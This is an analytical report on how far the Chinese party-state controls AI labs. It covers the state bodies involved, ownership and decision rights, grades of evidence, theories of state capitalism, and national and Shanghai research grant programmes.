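# State control of AI research in China: centralisation, nationalisation and the evidence

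## Who runs AI research in China, and how control over it can be known

AI research in China takes place in private companies, universities and state laboratories, all under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (together, the party-state). The party-state publishes plans for the technology, pays for laboratories and computing centres, invests in companies and vets AI products before the public can use them. But most of the country's leading models come from companies controlled by their founders or by large technology firms. The core AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and had more than 6,200 companies, according to *国务院常务会议解读｜国务院常务会议部署人工智能发展有关工作* (Wei, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

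Observers outside China disagree about how much these companies decide for themselves. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, started from an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show, and called the result "managed pluralism". Judging between these accounts requires knowing who the actors are and what kind of evidence supports each claim about them.

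### The party-state bodies

Ministries formally belong to the government, but political power lies with the Party, which supervises them through commissions above them and Party committees inside them. This description comes from *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide the policy analyst Sheehan wrote after the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI. Most of the table below follows that guide. The entry on the science commission also draws on Goodrich's *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission* (2024), and the entry on local governments also draws on Yu and on The Diplomat (2023).

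| Body | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party body that sets national science priorities and approves state laboratories, very large research projects and regional research zones |
| State Council | China's cabinet; issues the main development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The state planner; coordinates AI policy between ministries, leads the work on AI+ and has a large say over computing infrastructure |
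| Ministry of Science and Technology | Houses the science commission's office, advises the leadership and funds major national projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Leads on industrial uses of AI; its institutes set standards, test and certify |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The internet and data regulator; writes and enforces most binding AI rules, and runs the registration and testing of models before release |
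| Provincial and city governments | Found and fund laboratories, invest in companies and compete with one another for talent |

This division of labour is recent. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy traces how the lead passed from one body to another. The science ministry coordinated the 2017 plan. The CAC became prominent between 2020 and 2022, when the Party was tightening control over technology companies. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the leadership saw how far China had fallen behind, the NDRC, which is mainly responsible for economic growth, gained influence. Formal rank is also a poor guide to influence. The CAC doubles as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace chaired by Cai Qi, chief of staff to China's leader Xi Jinping, which gives the regulator close access to the top leadership.

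The State Council is less directly involved with the labs and leaves the detail to the bodies below it. Wei reported that, at a meeting on 29 June 2026, the council called for faster work on key technologies and very large computing clusters, and for support for companies that do basic research and "frontier exploration".

Much of the money and initiative behind AI research in China is local. According to The Diplomat, China chose to launch regional AI laboratories backed by rich cities rather than a few national ones. Beijing's city government and the science ministry supported the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in 2018. Two years later, they founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence with several leading universities, while Shanghai backed its own laboratory.

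### Three groups of labs

The organisations that train large models are technology giants, independent start-ups and state laboratories. The giants include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which had huge businesses in shopping, video or messaging before they trained language models and which fund their research from those businesses. This group is growing. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry that have begun to develop models from scratch.

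Among the start-ups, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI is a Beijing company founded in 2023, and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department. *Built and Owned* (2026), by the corporate-records firm WireScreen, lists these three with MiniMax and StepFun as the five leading independents, and reports that none of them began as a state-owned company.

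State laboratories such as BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory do work that a company might not take on alone. Peng Cheng, for instance, brings partners together and pools scarce computing power for training models, according to the German research institute MERICS.

The strongest models now come from the companies. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best publicly available closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot announced the model in October, it ranked fourth among all models, open and closed, on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, noted that it had overtaken models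 from the giant Xiaomi and from DeepSeek. The order changes quickly. In 2025 DeepSeek topped Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, which sorted 19 Chinese labs by the quality and quantity of their releases. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory have meanwhile put more of their effort into software tools, data platforms and model evaluation, and less into topping the rankings.

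The groups are connected by investment and by their leaders' careers. Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups WireScreen examined and Alibaba in three, although both companies train models that compete with the start-ups' own. Sixteen of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a 2025 list that WireScreen used had worked at Microsoft, most at its research laboratory in Beijing. They went on to run start-ups, corporate research departments and a state laboratory.

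### Three grades of evidence

Claims about state control of these labs rest on evidence that varies widely in strength. Some claims are documented in official texts or company filings. Others are reported by news organisations citing unnamed sources. The rest are inferred by analysts from those documents and reports.

A share register is a good example of documentary evidence. The register for Moonshot's Beijing company lists thirteen direct shareholders, including its founder, several investment funds and Tencent. None is a government body, which anyone with access to the Chinese corporate registry can check. WireScreen traced each fund's own investors and found government bodies several layers down. It calculated this from filed holdings, and no single document contains the result, so the finding depends on WireScreen's method as well as on the filings. Both findings concern ownership,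 which WireScreen warns can differ from control because of votes, board seats and nominee arrangements.

Official texts can show what policy is, but not whether it is followed. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which the industry ministry issued jointly with the CAC, the NDRC and other ministries, proves that those bodies agreed on a policy, but not that factories and labs carried it out. Drafts are weaker evidence still. In 2023 officials proposed that all the data used to train generative AI should comply with the state's information controls. Companies and scholars objected, and the final rule covered only output that the general public could see, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Quoting the draft as law would have greatly overstated the control. Company prospectuses can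 be more informative than either, because a firm selling shares has to tell investors about its risks. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors that it could not be sure regulators would always find it in compliance with China's AI rules.

A July 2026 story in The Straits Times is an example of the reported grade. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models and had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The story gives dates, companies and a subject, so later events can confirm or contradict it. Until then, readers have to trust the reporters' judgement of sources whose position and motives are hidden. A measure under consideration may also never take effect.

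Reports of this kind seem better supported as more outlets repeat them, but they still rest on one source until somebody finds a second. The House Homeland Security Committee repeated the claim about overseas access in its own report, properly marked "reportedly", and a careless reader could now cite a congressional document for it. Similarly, in September 2026 the news site The Information reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached the American company Anthropic. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) repeated the story under a headline that states the investigation as fact.

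Most of the large claims are inferences, and those drawn from plans can go out of date even if they were right when made. The 2025 Carnegie paper, for example, found neither a plan of action nor a division of duties among ministries in the AI+ initiative. It judged AI+ to be "more like a policy meme", a rallying cry that let lower-level officials mobilise money and people. That was a fair reading at the time, but the State Council has since issued a formal AI+ plan and put the NDRC in charge of carrying it out, so the description no longer holds.

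Analysts also look at the order in which Chinese agencies sign a regulation, which is one measure of their influence. The NDRC signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five others, and the Carnegie researchers took this as a sign of the NDRC's growing influence. Sheehan cites the same signature but acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and he has heard, but could not confirm, that one of the commission's vice-chairs runs a working group across the ministries. The American committees' conclusion that developers answer to Beijing is also an inference, and their investigation drew partly on classified briefings that readers cannot assess.

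### Why the record is thin

Some of the most effective instructions are never written down. Yu lists "informal guidance" among the ways officials move state-linked data centres away from the American chipmaker Nvidia, alongside tax breaks and procurement rules, which are written down. According to press accounts that the Carnegie researchers cite, provincial authorities in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, have told headhunters to stop recruiting from the firm. If so, there is probably no written record of the order, only the recollections of the people who gave and received it.

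Companies seldom supply the missing information. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot anywhere from the mid-teens to 36%, and WireScreen declined to give a figure because neither company has confirmed one. If companies don't confirm even an ownership stake, there is little reason to expect labs to describe their conversations with regulators.

Corporate structure also hides much of the private ownership. Most of the leading start-ups began with a foreign holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands, that sat above the Chinese company that employs the staff and earns the revenue. Venture investors and founders hold their shares in the foreign company, which files nothing in China and generally makes public disclosures only if it lists on a stock exchange. Domestic shareholders, including government bodies, hold theirs in the Chinese company. Chinese filings therefore show the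 state's shares fairly well and much of the private money poorly. This gap is narrowing because Chinese regulators have been pressing companies to give up foreign holding structures. StepFun dismantled its own in April 2026, and of WireScreen's five start-ups only MiniMax, which is listed, is sure to keep one.

The Party discloses least of all. It founded the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, but for fifteen months outsiders did not know who led it, according to South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. They found out in June 2024, when Ding, a vice premier, attended a science conference under the title of commission chair, which Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang heads the CCST* (2024) cites as evidence. Goodrich pieced together the rest of what he knew about the commission from scattered disclosures: a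 Beijing city report implied that it met about once a quarter, and a geological agency let slip that the commission had approved a deep-drilling project. China's long-range science plan for 2021 to 2035 had not appeared when he wrote, and he doubted that it ever would.

### What silence can show

The lack of a record is evidence that an event did not happen only if the event would have left a record. A state purchase of DeepSeek would have changed the shareholder register of its Hangzhou company. When WireScreen traced the register on 6 August 2026, the founder still held the great majority of the shares. The only state holding WireScreen found belonged to a national AI fund and came to well under 1%. This is evidence that the state had not bought the company by that date, though it cannot rule out a purchase since. A telephone call asking the founder to train his next model on Chinese chips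 would not have changed any register, so the lack of a record of such a call is not evidence either way.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who suspects more control than the record contains. Goodrich found almost no public reference to the science commission in connection with AI, and concluded that it was "almost certainly playing a role behind closed doors". He is probably right, given that the commission approves state laboratories and large research projects and its office is inside a ministry that funds AI. But the lack of public references is not evidence of such a role. The commission's known powers make it likely that it has some part in AI policy, but they don't show which decisions it takes or whether it has ever overruled a company.

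## How analysts tell centralisation from nationalisation

Nationalisation is the transfer of a company's ownership or legal control to the state. Centralisation is the movement of decisions about many labs to one central authority, whoever owns them. Either can happen without the other, though writers on Chinese AI often treat them as one process. If three Chinese cities each bought a local AI company and let the three keep competing, the companies would be nationalised without being centralised. If a ministry in Beijing began dividing the country's advanced chips among private labs, it would centralise decisions without changing who owns the labs, so share registers would not show the change.

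Both centralisation and nationalisation have happened in older Chinese industries. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015), a law article on how the Chinese state deals with companies, describes a steel takeover and a price freeze. In 2009 the state-owned Shandong Steel acquired 67% of Rizhao Steel, a private rival in the same province, despite repeated objections from Rizhao's owner. The provincial government planned the deal, so the state gained a company without Beijing taking over any decisions. A year later the NDRC, the state planner, was worried about food inflation. It called in executives of the main cooking-oil producers and ordered them to hold their prices for four months. They complied, although cooking oil was not among the few goods whose prices the NDRC could legally set. A central body had taken over a decision that belonged to several companies, without acquiring any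 shares in them.

### Seven decision rights

One party rarely holds all the control over a lab. Control is easier to study as a set of decision rights, each the power to decide one matter. Seven of these rights cover most of what people mean by control of a lab.

| Decision right | The lab or its investors hold it when | The state holds it when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | founders, staff and private investors own most of the shares | government bodies own most of the shares, directly or through funds |
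| Votes | private holders can carry a shareholder or board vote | a state holder can carry or block one, even with a small stake |
| Leaders | the founder or board appoints the chief executive and head of research | officials or a Party body appoint or remove them |
| Research agenda | the lab's own people choose the problems and the methods | officials assign projects or forbid them |
| Unpublished results | the lab decides who sees them | the lab must show them to officials, or to rivals whom officials name |
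| Compute | the lab buys or rents its chips and divides them among projects | officials decide how much it gets and for what work |
| Release | the lab decides when a model comes out and who may use it | an agency can stop, delay or limit the release |

Strictly speaking, nationalisation concerns ownership and votes. Centralisation can happen in any row of the table if one central body gains the same right over many labs.

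Who owns a lab does not always show who controls its research, as two hypothetical cases illustrate. In the first, a city government owns an institute outright and pays its salaries. It hired a mathematician as director on a five-year contract, and she chooses the projects, buys the chips and decides what to publish. The city can replace her when the contract ends, but until then it does not direct the research. In the second, a founder owns all of a company that trains its models at a state computing centre, which gives time only to projects on a ministry's list. Officials read the company's results before publication, and an agency must approve each release. The founder can sell the company or dismiss his staff, but the state decides what the company works on and who may use the product.

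Estimates of state control over real companies can also differ depending on whether they are based on ownership, votes or management. In 2012 a holding company owned 30.76% of ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, and two state-owned bodies together owned 51% of the holding company. Analysts calculate look-through ownership by multiplying the stakes along the chain, which gives those bodies about 16% of ZTE. But a majority owner can normally decide how a holding company votes all its shares, so together the two bodies could command almost 31% of the votes. Under what Milhaupt and Zheng call the ZTE model, the state shareholders signed management over to the private minority shareholders in return for a guaranteed minimum profit, which left the state very little control over management.

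Governments elsewhere also take individual ownership rights without buying companies. In March 2009, as Milhaupt and Zheng note, the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors by threatening to withhold rescue money. The government did not acquire its 60% stake in the carmaker until June.

### From visibility to seizure

Triolo (2026), in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, applied this way of thinking to frontier AI. Triolo, whom The Cairo Review's *Editor’s Note* identifies as technology policy lead at the consultancy DGA ASG, wrote after the US Department of War had clashed with the American lab Anthropic over military uses of its models. He thought the word "nationalization" hid what the two sides were fighting over, which was who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. Formal seizure of a company, in his account,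 is only the far end of a continuum. The path he considers most likely for the United States runs through three stages before it:

- Visibility. Labs report on their models, large computing clusters and safety incidents, and let the government run evaluations.
- Conditional permission. The government gets access to major training runs, restricts some releases and has a say over capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons.
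- Operational integration. Labs develop classified models and come to depend on defence contracts, while the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.
- Seizure. This becomes a serious option only if the earlier stages fail to give the government what it wants, or after a crisis.

Visibility affects the right to unpublished results, and conditional permission affects release. Operational integration extends to compute and the research agenda. Ownership and voting rights change hands only at seizure, so a government could move most of the way along the continuum while every lab remained private.

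Triolo drew up these stages for the United States, so they fit China loosely. An American administration has to build each stage under legal and political pressure, but Chinese companies already have to register models with the internet regulator before releasing them to the public. They are also subject to data rules, cybersecurity reviews, state procurement and unwritten guidance. Triolo calls the Chinese pattern "state steering" and gives two reasons why Beijing prefers it to takeovers.

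One reason for a government not to nationalise a company is that it gains little from ownership if it can already shape what the company does through permits, contracts and access to computing power.

The other reason is that nationalisation could weaken the labs. Frontier labs depend on researchers who could work elsewhere, on quick product cycles and on founders who expect to profit. A nationalised lab that lost its best people and answered mainly to officials could fall behind even with privileged access to state chips. Triolo infers that Beijing understands this, because its policy documents repeatedly mention attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms. That inference is weak, because governments put such phrases into industrial plans for many reasons, and the documents do not record anyone rejecting a takeover because researchers might leave.

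### When Beijing might go further

Triolo lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

1. A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable while its owners resist state guidance, especially on military, security or social matters.
2. A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or a flow of sensitive information that the censors cannot contain.
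3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, whether over Taiwan, in a military confrontation with the United States, or through sanctions that threaten China's supply of computing power and models.
4. American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold of capability while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's. Triolo thinks this may be the most important of the five.
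5. The state loses its hold on computing power, for instance because leading labs rely on offshore data centres, foreign cloud services or foreign capital structures that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, he expects Beijing to try other measures before expropriation: tighter licensing, a larger Party presence inside companies, compulsory government access to models, controlled allocation of compute, partnerships with state firms or national laboratories, limits on overseas access and direct instructions. Beijing could make a lab "function like a national asset without changing the nameplate on the door". It would formally nationalise only a firm that was both central and still unmanageable after these measures.

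The list is one analyst's judgement. No Chinese official text sets out such conditions, and some are so loose that almost any tense year would meet them. The list is mainly useful for sorting events. Regulators' pressure on companies such as StepFun to give up foreign holding structures falls under the fifth condition. The limits on overseas access to models that officials were reportedly considering in July would be one of the softer moves. Neither would be a step into state ownership, although a writer who uses "nationalisation" for every increase in control would count both as nationalisation.

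Recent American policy weakens the usual contrast between a free American industry and a commanded Chinese one. An American executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing for frontier models and invited labs to give the government access up to 30 days before release. In the same period, the government directed a temporary restriction on Fable 5, a public Anthropic model that the company considered ready for use. Triolo could not say which official or agency had the authority to decide such a case, and he thought the labs, their cloud providers, the intelligence agencies and the White House had improvised. The state had taken over the right to decide on release, at least for a time, at a company in which it held no controlling stake.

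Triolo concludes that China is further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume, but closer than the United States to steering its labs in practice. He also expects the two systems to go wrong in different ways. American labs may keep so much freedom that, in a crisis, the government intervenes hastily and on doubtful legal grounds. Chinese officials may steer labs a little more each year until founders and researchers lose the room to experiment.

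### Theories of Chinese state capitalism

Scholars questioned whether ownership was a good guide to control in China long before the question arose for AI labs. Milhaupt and Zheng argued that the state has less control over the companies it owns, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

Milhaupt and Zheng's best evidence on state-owned companies is a failed order. In March 2010, the agency that holds the central government's shares in its largest companies told 78 of them to leave the property market, because housing prices were soaring and property was not their main business. Although the agency owned the parent companies outright, fewer than a quarter had obeyed by December 2012, and many of the 78 had expanded their property holdings. The government also struggled to extract money from its companies. The central state firms paid dividends in 2012, but more than 92%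 of the total went back to them as subsidies. Milhaupt and Zheng attribute this to the difficulty of supervision. Officials have to watch managers, other officials have to watch those officials, and the groups are so large, some with over 100 subsidiaries, that nobody at the top can follow what they do.

Milhaupt and Zheng looked up the founders or controlling figures of China's 100 largest private companies and found that 95 were current or former members of political bodies such as the People's Congresses. Eight of the ten largest internet companies had similar ties. These memberships show that companies and the state are close, but not which influences the other. In Milhaupt and Zheng's view, companies often influence the state. They call this "capture", which covers anything from bribery to an alliance in which a firm delivers what leaders want and receives loans, subsidies or protection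 in return.

Under China's older state capitalism, officials used ownership, cheap credit and industrial policy mainly to make the economy grow. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue in *China’s Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* that since around the end of the 2000s, fear of domestic unrest, financial instability and dependence on Western technology has led the leadership to put political control ahead of rapid growth. They call the new model party-state capitalism and identify two marks of it. The Party has extended its authority inside companies, through changes in corporate governance and through state investment funds, and it has set political red lines for businesspeople.

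The disagreement with Milhaupt and Zheng partly reflects when their cases took place. The failed property order and most of the other cases in *Beyond Ownership* date from 2009 to 2013, the start of the period in which Pearson and her co-authors see the Party tightening its hold. A state company that ignored Beijing in 2011 might not dare to now. Pearson and her co-authors also limit their claim to part of the economy, chiefly large companies in strategic sectors and firms whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Frontier AI labs, including small ones, fit that description well.

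Research on AI companies suggests a milder form of state control. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, studied corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and grouped their findings by the state's role as investor, regulator or customer. As an investor, the state usually holds a minority stake. It can influence strategy through board seats or preferred shares, while private managers, often the founders, run the business. As regulators, local governments rely more on subsidies and tax breaks than on orders, and companies help to shape the rules. As a customer, the state restricts what companies may do with government data, so many of them train on other material. This counts against a common theory that Chinese AI thrives because officials give companies unlimited data.

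In Cheng and Lim's account, the state holds some votes, but the companies keep control of their leadership and daily operations. Their sources are much better suited to finding board seats than private conversations, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public information does not capture every channel of influence. The companies they name as case studies, including Baidu, Huawei and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, were also large and established well before the current model start-ups appeared.

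A fourth account, *China scaling AI like platform company* (Yang and Zhang, 2026), compares the Chinese state to Apple or Nvidia, which set the terms on which other companies build products without owning those companies. The government chooses a direction, opens pilot zones, buys early products and coordinates standards, and private firms compete fiercely within that structure. For humanoid robots, the authorities brought together more than 120 companies, academic institutions and industry groups to agree on common standards. In this account, making the whole industry cheaper and stronger matters more than any one firm's profits. Yang and Zhang give the example of solar power, where many Chinese manufacturers are struggling but China controls more than 80% of the supply chain. They grant that the approach also produces bad investments and chronic overcapacity.

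The analogy explains how a state might direct an industry while caring little who owns it, but it misleads in one respect, because a platform has one operator. In the "managed pluralism" that Yu describes, provinces and cities also help to build the platform, and they compete for talent and for investments in favoured industries. She calls the method "infrastructural statecraft": governments help to plan the energy, chips, data centres and training that AI companies need, then invite the companies in. A lab that several cities want can bargain with all of them. The state as a whole may therefore be deeply involved with a lab that no central authority directs.

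All these scholars would agree that a share register alone doesn't show who controls a lab, but they would expect different outcomes when a lab and the state disagree. Milhaupt and Zheng would expect bargaining, which a well-connected company might win. Pearson and colleagues would expect the company to give way once the matter touched the Party's security. Cheng and Lim's findings suggest that officials would try money first. Open conflicts between labs and officials are therefore the most informative events for an observer, but both sides have more reason to hide them than any other evidence.

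### A power held and a power used

Many American analysts consider China's private labs to be "nationalized in all but name", as Triolo puts it. There is a good case for that view. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which Pearson and her co-authors quote, says that organisations and citizens "shall support, assist in and cooperate in national intelligence work". A company that refused would have little protection, since the Party holds the real power to make law and officials have wide discretion in writing administrative rules. The owner of Rizhao Steel tried to resist by moving 30% of its assets into a company listed in Hong Kong, but he still lost control of the firm.

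The argument's strongest step is that a founder who knows all this will work out what officials want and do it before they ask. There will be no orders to discover, because officials won't need to give any. If so, an absence of orders is what we should expect to see under complete control, and private ownership is a permission that the Party can withdraw whenever it likes.

This argument is partly right. Private ownership would probably not protect a Chinese lab in a war, and anyone forecasting what Beijing could do in an emergency should assume it could take any lab it wanted. But the argument is weaker when used to describe who runs the labs now.

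The legal duty in Article 7 concerns intelligence work, so it does not by itself show that the state controls a lab. It could plausibly force a lab to hand over unpublished results, but it does not give officials the right to choose a research director or have a say in which model the lab trains next. A claim that officials hold either of those rights needs its own evidence.

The power to give orders also does not guarantee obedience. The state owned the 78 companies told to leave the property market and could dismiss their managers, yet most of them stayed in. The Party has tightened its control since then, so we cannot infer from this case how companies behave today. But full ownership and a clear order were once not enough to make companies comply, which is a problem for a theory that treats the mere possibility of an order as enough for control.

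Research is also harder to command than prices. An official can check in any shop whether the price of cooking oil has gone up. To direct a lab's research, he would have to know which line of work was promising and whether a disappointing result came from bad luck or a lack of effort. He can forbid a project or cut off its supply of chips far more easily than he can make researchers produce good ideas. Latent power may give the state something close to a veto over release while leaving most of the research agenda with the researchers.

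The Party has spent the past decade extending its authority inside companies, which it would have had little reason to do if private ownership were already a formality. This suggests officials found their general power too imprecise for what they wanted. But they may only have been closing the last gaps in their control, and the public record does not rule that out.

The dispute is easier to test when the claim is about a specific right at a specific lab. The most direct evidence that the state had used the right would be a written order, or a company prospectus that disclosed one. Without either, an observer could look for a lab that drops an announced plan, to its own disadvantage, soon after meeting officials, or for several rivals that make the same unprofitable change at the same time, as the cooking-oil producers did. Punishment after a refusal would also be strong evidence. If a lab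 openly ignored a known official wish and suffered no consequences, that would show that the power had limits, or at least that officials had chosen not to use it.

Obedience in advance is the hardest to detect, because the only one of these signs it leaves is that the lab acts against its own interests. The only useful cases are therefore those in which the lab's interests conflict with the state's wishes. DeepSeek's work with Huawei is not yet such a case. In The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*, Zhang writes that DeepSeek has reportedly adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. She interprets the national AI fund's investment in the lab, then still being negotiated, as a way to keep its products in line with China's strategic aims. That may be the fund's purpose, but a lab that cannot get enough Nvidia chips has its own reasons to make its models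 run on Huawei's, with or without a state investor. Evidence of control would be much stronger if DeepSeek turned down Nvidia chips that it could afford and legally buy.

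## How the state sets research priorities and runs joint programmes

Chinese officials write more about the research agenda than about any of the other six decision rights. The leadership names a priority, the State Council puts it into a plan, ministries turn the plan into calls for proposals, and universities, institutes and companies compete for the grants. The wording gets more specific and harder to ignore at each step. Officials can satisfy a request to "explore" something in many ways, but a team that accepts a grant has promised specific results by a set date.

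### From the 2017 plan to a grant

The State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan's goal was for China to become the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In October 2018 Xi devoted a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party, to AI. He asked scientists for breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, regards that session as the moment the plan became an operating programme. Ministries had already begun to write their own shorter plans. The industry ministry's plan, which ran to 2020, included metrics that officials could use to measure progress (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018).

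China's Ministry of Science and Technology funded research under the 2017 plan through a "major project" on new-generation AI. The ministry offered about 534 million yuan for 21 research tasks in its 2021 guidelines, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021). In the covering notice, *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021), it asked for an initial proposal of about 3,000 characters, followed by a full one. It also wanted each project to bring together the country's strongest teams to work on the problem jointly.

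In May 2022, officials circulated a consultation draft for the next round, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), and the comments seem to have led to changes. One task in the draft, on modelling how pupils learn, required predictions of their progress to be at least 85% accurate. By August the ministry had renamed the task and dropped the 85% threshold. As a rule, the experts who helped write the guidelines could not apply for the funding.

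The final version, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), came out on 12 August 2022 with 472 million yuan for 16 tasks. One of them was foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. ChatGPT was still more than three months away. The ministry was willing to fund up to eight projects on foundation models, each with no more than four institutions, and attached these conditions:

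- Each project would last one year, after which the ministry would renew the best. Most other tasks ran for three to five years.
- Teams had to release their methods or algorithms under a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0 or its Chinese counterpart, Mulan.
- They had to take standard tests on a platform that the programme chose, and the scores would weigh heavily in decisions about renewal.
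- The goals included training on a thousand-node cluster of Chinese chips, and multimodal models of at least 100 billion parameters that led the world on recognised benchmarks. A team could choose some of the goals and leave the rest.

A lab that took this money shared control over several decisions with officials for the length of the project. Officials set the broad problem, decided in advance that the methods would be open, and would see comparable test results. The lab still chose its own leaders and controlled any work funded from other sources.

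The sums were modest. After setting aside 40 million yuan for young scientists, the ministry had an average of less than 29 million yuan for each of the other 15 tasks. But for most applied work, including foundation models, applicants had to find at least two yuan from local governments, companies or their own funds for every yuan from the central government. The ministry therefore influenced the use of much more money than it spent. The requirement also favoured applicants who already had rich backers.

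Most tasks had room for one project, but the ministry could fund two when the best proposals scored almost equally and took clearly different technical approaches. It would compare the two projects after the first stage and then decide how to continue. So some of the duplication in Chinese AI research is deliberate, and the ministry did not want a single national team for each problem.

The last step, from grant to result, is the hardest to trace. *Factuality Matters* (2025), a paper on generating and editing structured images, acknowledges two national grants whose numbers begin with 2022. They may well come from this round, but the acknowledgement does not name a task. It also credits funders in Hong Kong, Ningbo, Zhejiang, Guangdong and Singapore, so it does not show how much of the work resulted from the national programme.

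A smaller programme in Shanghai is better documented. In April 2025 the city's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly published a call for basic research on large models (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology, *关于发布2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). Its first topic was how robots could explore their surroundings and teach themselves skills, with funding for two projects at 500,000 yuan each. Any organisation in the city could apply. The list of winners (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology, *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项（第一批）立项清单*) opens with two projects on that topic, one each at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Fudan University. The first nine grants all went to universities or institutes linked to them. A grant of 500,000 yuan can support a few researchers for a year, but it would not change the plans of a company training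 frontier models.

### Which targets bind anyone

Plans for AI contain many numbers, and foreign readers often take them for orders. The main targets since 2017 are these:

| Document | Deadline | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 AI plan | 2020 | Core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan |
| 2017 AI plan | 2025 | Core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan; major breakthroughs in basic theory |
| 2017 AI plan | 2030 | Core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan; "world's primary AI innovation center" |
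| AI+ plan, August 2025 | 2027 | Adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications above 70% |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | 2030 | The same adoption rate above 90% |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | 2035 | An "intelligent economy and society" |
| AI + Manufacturing, January 2026 | 2027 | Three to five general-purpose models in use in manufacturing; 1,000 industrial agents; 500 demonstration uses |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 2030 | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |

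The 2017 figures come from ChinAI Archive's *The Plan* and, for 2030, from Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017). The 2035 aim is in the timeline of MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay on industrial policy, gives the AI+ percentages and the manufacturing targets. The essay applies the percentages to the integration of AI into six areas of the economy and government, but the State Council's text applies them to the narrower spread of new devices, agents and similar applications.

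Official figures for 2025 put the core AI industry at three times that year's target and above the target for 2030. This is weak evidence that the plan worked, because the planners could not have foreseen the worldwide boom that began with ChatGPT, and the definition of the core industry may have widened since 2017. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

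Five-year plans divide their headline indicators into binding ones, which officials must meet, and expected ones, which describe where planners think the economy will go. Most of the language about AI is softer than either, using verbs such as "support", "promote" and "explore". The AI+ percentages look firmer, but no rule requires companies to buy AI agents. The percentages still have influence because provincial and city leaders win promotion by showing results in fields that Beijing has marked as strategic, which gives mayors a reason to subsidise local firms. American Affairs therefore reads the manufacturing numbers as signs of direction, with the details left to local officials.

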